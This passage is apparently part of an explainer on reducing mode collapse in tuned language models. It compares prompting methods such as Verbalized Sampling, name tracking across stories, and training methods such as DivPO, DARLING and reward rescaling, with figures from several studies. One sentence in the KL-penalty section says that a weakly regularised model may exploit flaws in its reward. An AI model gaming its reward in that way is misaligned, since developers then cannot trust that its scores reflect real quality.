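Verbalized Sampling produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one at a time. However, asking for a plain list without probabilities produced most of that gain: 59% of it for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

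The benefit of asking for probabilities is less clear. When people rated the variety of pairs of stories on a four-point scale, stories requested one at a time scored 2.74, those from plain lists 2.76, and those from Verbalized Sampling 3.06. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, its coverage score was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%.

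Zhang and colleagues also report that the method recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, whose base model had a diversity score of 22.5. After DPO, the tuned model scored 5.3 when asked for one text at a time and about 15 with Verbalized Sampling. The method therefore raised diversity to two-thirds of the base model's level, but it restored only about 56% of what post-training had removed, because the tuned model already scored 5.3 without it.

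The effect on quality depends on the version. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, the basic version lowered quality scores by about 4 points for smaller models and 3 for larger ones. Poems typically scored between 60 and 66. When the model reasoned before listing its answers, quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. Longer lists were more varied but lower in quality.

Accuracy and safety barely changed. On 300 factual questions, the models' top answer was correct 32.9% of the time with the basic version and 31.0% with direct requests. The models refused 97.5% of harmful requests with the basic version and 98.2% with direct requests. The main drawback is that the model writes five answers to supply one.

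In these tests, diversity increased roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the method will suit more capable models, but the newest models they tested date from 2025.

### Why someone has to make a random draw

A list gives one person variety, but two people can still end up with the same answer. Suppose everyone who asks for five coffee jokes gets the same five in the same order, and everyone uses the first. They all end up with the same joke. If each person instead picks one of the five at random with equal chances, two people match 20% of the time. With the probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' example, which range from 0.07 to 0.18, they match about 22% of the time.

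Real lists can be nearly this repetitive. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it answered California 95 times out of 100. With Verbalized Sampling, it answered California only 5 times and named 20 states in total. But the model wrote 20 answers per list, so 100 answers would be five lists. If California appeared once on each list, and the five lists together named only 20 states, every list must have contained the same 20.

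The random draw also has to happen outside the model, because a model that cannot choose at random will not choose well from its own list. An app can draw automatically, or a person can roll a die. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another method, String Seed of Thought, which uses a random string as a source of variation.

Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. The model proposed several replies at each turn, and a program picked one at random. This method produced donations closer to those of real people than direct prompting did, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model the researchers had fine-tuned on real conversations.

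Whether the draw should follow the stated probabilities depends on its purpose. For US states, GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were fairly close to how often each state appears in web text. Following them is useful for imitating what people write, but popular answers are still drawn most often. Giving every answer an equal chance produces more variety, but risks picking answers that the model included only to fill out the list.

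### Tracking names across stories

Each random draw is independent of earlier ones, so a name that often appears on a model's lists will keep coming back. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared several ways to prevent this, using 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in four languages between May and July 2026. They measured the chance that two characters in the same model's stories shared a name. The table gives averages for 19 of the models, excluding Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters.

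| Method | Chance of a shared name |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% |
| A ban on the model's 20 most common names | 1.6% |
| A reviewer that checks names and asks for changes | 1.0% |
| Five sets of names, with a random draw | 0.8% |
| Five sets of names, with tracking across stories | 0.4% |

Simply telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20.

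The ban reduced matches on the models' usual names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches on other names rose to 1.4%. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used the name Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B named far more characters under the ban, including 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine, and its chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

For most models the ban still removed more repetition than it created, but the new names were often strange. The share of names that appear in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

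The most effective method combines Verbalized Sampling with a running count of the names used. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. For each name, a program looks up the share of characters who have it, both in the model's earlier stories and in the current run, and takes the higher figure. The program then picks the most probable set in which every name is below 2%, fills in the placeholders and updates the count.

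Most of the improvement came from the five sets and the random draw, which cut the rate to 0.8% without any tracking. But tracking clearly reduced the use of persistent favourites. Elara remained the top name in 209 stories that Qwen 3.5 9B wrote without tracking, given to 9% to 12% of characters, but soon almost disappeared when tracking was used.

The 0.4% figure counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. For first names alone, the rate with tracking was 1.0%, barely better than the reviewer's 1.1%. The method also used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly.

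Readers did not clearly prefer the treated stories. Three people, one of them a study author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the tracked names more natural in 6 of 8 decided comparisons with the untreated stories, but judged the untreated story more creative in 7 of 10. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Changing the names also does not make the plots more varied. Most of the stories in the study had to include five given images or words. Without that requirement, the stories were more alike, whatever method was used for the names.

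### Choosing different preference pairs

Developers can also train a model to give varied answers, so that users need no special prompt. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only which pairs of responses a model learns from. In DPO, developers often pair the highest-scoring response in a sample with the lowest-scoring one. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) instead pairs the rarest response from a high-scoring group with the most common one from a low-scoring group. The model learns to prefer good answers that it seldom gives over bad ones that it gives often.

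Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO by asking Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, 10,000 times. For each attribute, they calculated the number of different values as a share of valid responses, then averaged the three shares. The original model scored 24.1%. Training on fresh samples reduced the score to 8.5% with DPO and raised it to 54.1% with DivPO. The paper calls this 45.6% more diversity, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, and the DivPO score is more than six times the DPO score.

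This was an easy test, because training and testing used the same request. In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. When the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories, those based on DivPO lists contained only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO lists. Variety in a plan may therefore shrink when an ordinary tuned model writes the text.

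The method needs a pool of sampled responses for each training request, a reward model to score them and a way to measure how rare each one is. Developers can choose how far below the top score a response may fall and still count as good, and a looser limit gives more variety but lower quality.

### Rewarding answers that differ

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes variety part of the reward. Its method, diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING), samples eight responses to each request. A classifier groups the responses that have the same meaning, and training multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other seven that differ from it. If six of the eight are the same joke, each of those six differs from only two of the other seven, so it keeps 2/7 of its score. A joke unlike all the others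 keeps its full score.

Multiplying the scores for quality and variety means that a strange but useless response earns little reward. If training added the scores instead, a model could earn a high reward for variety alone.

The table shows results for models trained on 10,000 real chat requests. Diversity is the number of distinct responses per request on NoveltyBench, and the win rates come from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge.

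| Model | Training | Distinct responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the public tuned version | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None beyond the public tuned version | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING improved quality more than ordinary GRPO did, so variety did not require a loss of quality. It mostly preserved the smaller model's existing variety and raised the number of distinct responses from the larger model by 44%.

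The diversity results may be somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements that NoveltyBench uses to decide whether two responses differ. The comparison also starts from tuned models, so it does not measure how much of the base model's variety the method restored.

An example from the DARLING paper shows both the method's benefit and a possible side effect. A user asks for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without an explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it added a long justification every time.

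### Correcting for how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling to correct for the extra reinforcement that common answers receive. The method divides an answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. If one correct answer appears six times in a group of eight and another appears once, the common answer gets a reward of about 1.33 each time and the rare one gets 8. The total reward for each answer is then 8.

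This small change to GRPO needs no extra model and almost no extra computing power. It improved coverage on reasoning problems and let a simple agent find all four equally rewarded regions of a grid, whereas ordinary GRPO converged on only one.

In theory, training makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would have probabilities of about 53% and 47%, compared with 88% and 12% under the usual objective with β at 0.05. But poor answers that receive some reward also keep a share of the output. With one excellent answer worth 1.0 and twenty poor ones worth 0.1 each, the poor answers would together make up two-thirds of the output. The method therefore suits tasks where bad answers receive no reward.

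It also needs a way to count matching answers. That is easy for numbers or molecules, but two stories almost never match exactly, so a developer would need something like DARLING's classifier.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rescale rewards to correct for the reference model's bias towards some answers. The optimal distribution then gives substantial probability to every kind of high-reward answer.

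This can work because the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability *p*₀ by exp(*r*/β), so adding β log(1/*p*₀) to a good answer's reward cancels *p*₀. This makes two methods equally likely even if the reference model uses one 45% of the time and the other 5%. The correction can be small because the optimum is sensitive to small differences in reward, which is also why collapse occurs. If β is 0.001, the rarer method needs only about 0.002 more reward than the common one.

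GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method increased diversity and improved performance in both language models and models that design molecules. It worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, but neither penalty was enough on its own.

Simply weakening the KL penalty is riskier. *SAGE* (2026) reviews such attempts in mathematics and code, and notes that they can widen the range of solutions but often make training unstable. The model may exploit flaws in the reward or become less accurate on its first attempt.

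### Preserving the base model's choice of subject

Annotation-anchored training is meant to prevent the loss of variety during SFT. Springer and colleagues start from the idea that SFT should change how a model writes about a subject but not which subjects it chooses.

One method first adds short labels, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", to the base model's training text, so the model learns to predict a wide range of labels as well as the text that follows. During supervised fine-tuning, each example response also has labels, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It learns to write a good response that fits the labels, while its choice of labels changes little. When a user makes a request, the model first writes labels that set a direction, then writes the response. Software can hide the labels from the user.

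The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. For the largest, the entropy of features such as a story's location and genre was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method. The new method thus closes about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, which is the basis for the claim of six times less collapse. Its average accuracy on standard tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT.

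The main drawback is that developers must label the base model's training data. Much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers added labels only during SFT, so a company could not cheaply apply the method to an existing model. The tests also stopped after SFT and used models far smaller than commercial assistants. Later preference tuning might still narrow the choice of labels or the way the model writes about them.

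Other methods let a user or program select a kind of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model to respond differently to special tokens that each stand for a mode. *PRISM* also includes a control for variety. In mathematics and code, it kept a model's attempts varied during later reinforcement learning, whereas a model that started from ordinary SFT collapsed.

### What diversity measures can miss

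A training method can increase variety by one measure while the texts stay alike in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined how stories open and how their emotions develop. Both became more uniform even when the training method was meant to preserve diversity.

The paper's preliminary explanation is that developers usually check such methods by comparing wording or embeddings, while the preference data also contains hidden preferences for certain kinds of story. Training can then exploit and amplify those preferences without lowering the diversity score. For example, a model might learn to set each story in a different city while every hero still starts in despair and ends in hope.

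Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar problem with sentence openings, which they measured as the first four words. In one set of stories, telling the model to avoid clichés raised the share of the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%. In a version of Gemma trained against overused phrases, English openings were half as concentrated, but the most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before.

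Adding every such feature to the reward would be impractical because nobody has a complete list. Annotation-anchored training covers more features because its labels describe many aspects of a text. But SFT could still make emotional arcs uniform if the labels leave them out.

### Whether prompting can repair the loss

Some researchers doubt that anything short of new training can restore variety. After changing the sampling settings, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Karouzos and colleagues concluded, after removing the written reasoning, that post-training builds the narrowing into the weights. But neither test involved asking a model for several answers and drawing one at random.

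The prompting results show that a tuned model can still produce many of the answers it rarely gives by default. Training could still have changed the weights, which determine how the model responds to every kind of request. It may have made the model predictable when asked for a single joke but left it fairly varied when asked for a list of jokes.

Prompting does not fully restore variety, though. With Verbalized Sampling, Tulu 3 was still much less diverse than its base model, and the prompts that Springer and colleagues tried did not close the gap either. Tuned models can also lose the ability to argue for a particular side on request, in which case a list they generate might omit that side's view.

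Both sides therefore claim more than the evidence supports. Changing the sampling settings does little for a strongly collapsed answer, but prompting can recover a substantial part of the lost variety. Fully restoring it probably requires training, though only the annotation method came close to a base model's variety, and only in small models.

### Varying answers between users

Reducing homogenisation means giving different people different answers. Asking for a list or for "another joke" mainly adds variety within one conversation. It adds variety across users only if they pick different items, which is likely if they choose at random but may not happen if they share the same tastes.

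Tracking works across users only if those users share a count. A company could keep one for all the stories its assistant writes, but a program on one author's computer would have no record of other authors' stories. Plots and arguments would also be much harder to count than names.

DivPO, DARLING and the reward corrections change how a model answers each separate request, so they can help people who ask once and never think about variety. DARLING's test fits this situation too, because it counts distinct responses among separate samples. But if every company trained its models to spread their answers over the same small set, users of different products would still often receive the same answer.

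Software can also reword requests automatically. In Jang and colleagues' tests, this made answers more varied at no extra cost. An assistant could do this without the user noticing, though it would have to preserve the request's meaning.

### Whether personalisation would help

Personalisation could make answers vary between users without relying on chance. A model might write different stories for a retired sailor and a nurse in Lagos if it had those details about them. Under the matching formula, personalisation would help if it gave the two users different most likely answers.

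Descriptions of people change models' answers to some extent. In Jang and colleagues' tests, imaginary Democrats and Republicans gave significantly different answers to 27 of 50 survey questions. But GPT-4o usually gave the same answer every time it received the same description and question. Personalisation of this kind can give different groups different answers while giving everyone within a group the same one. If an assistant gave each of 20 equally large groups its own fixed story, two random users would get the same story only 5% of the time, but two members of the same group always would.

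Combining descriptions with varied wording worked better. The two parties' imaginary members then differed on 33 of the 50 questions, and the correlation between the size of the differences and real survey results rose from 0.57 to 0.68. This suggests that an assistant should use what it knows about a person to shift the range of likely answers, while still leaving room for chance.

Personalisation has drawbacks that a random draw does not. A model may rely on stereotypes about a user's age or politics. An assistant that keeps returning to what someone liked before could also narrow what that person sees, even as different people's answers diverge. Jang and colleagues tested only short descriptions of six demographic facts, and a long history of real conversations would give a model much more information about the user.
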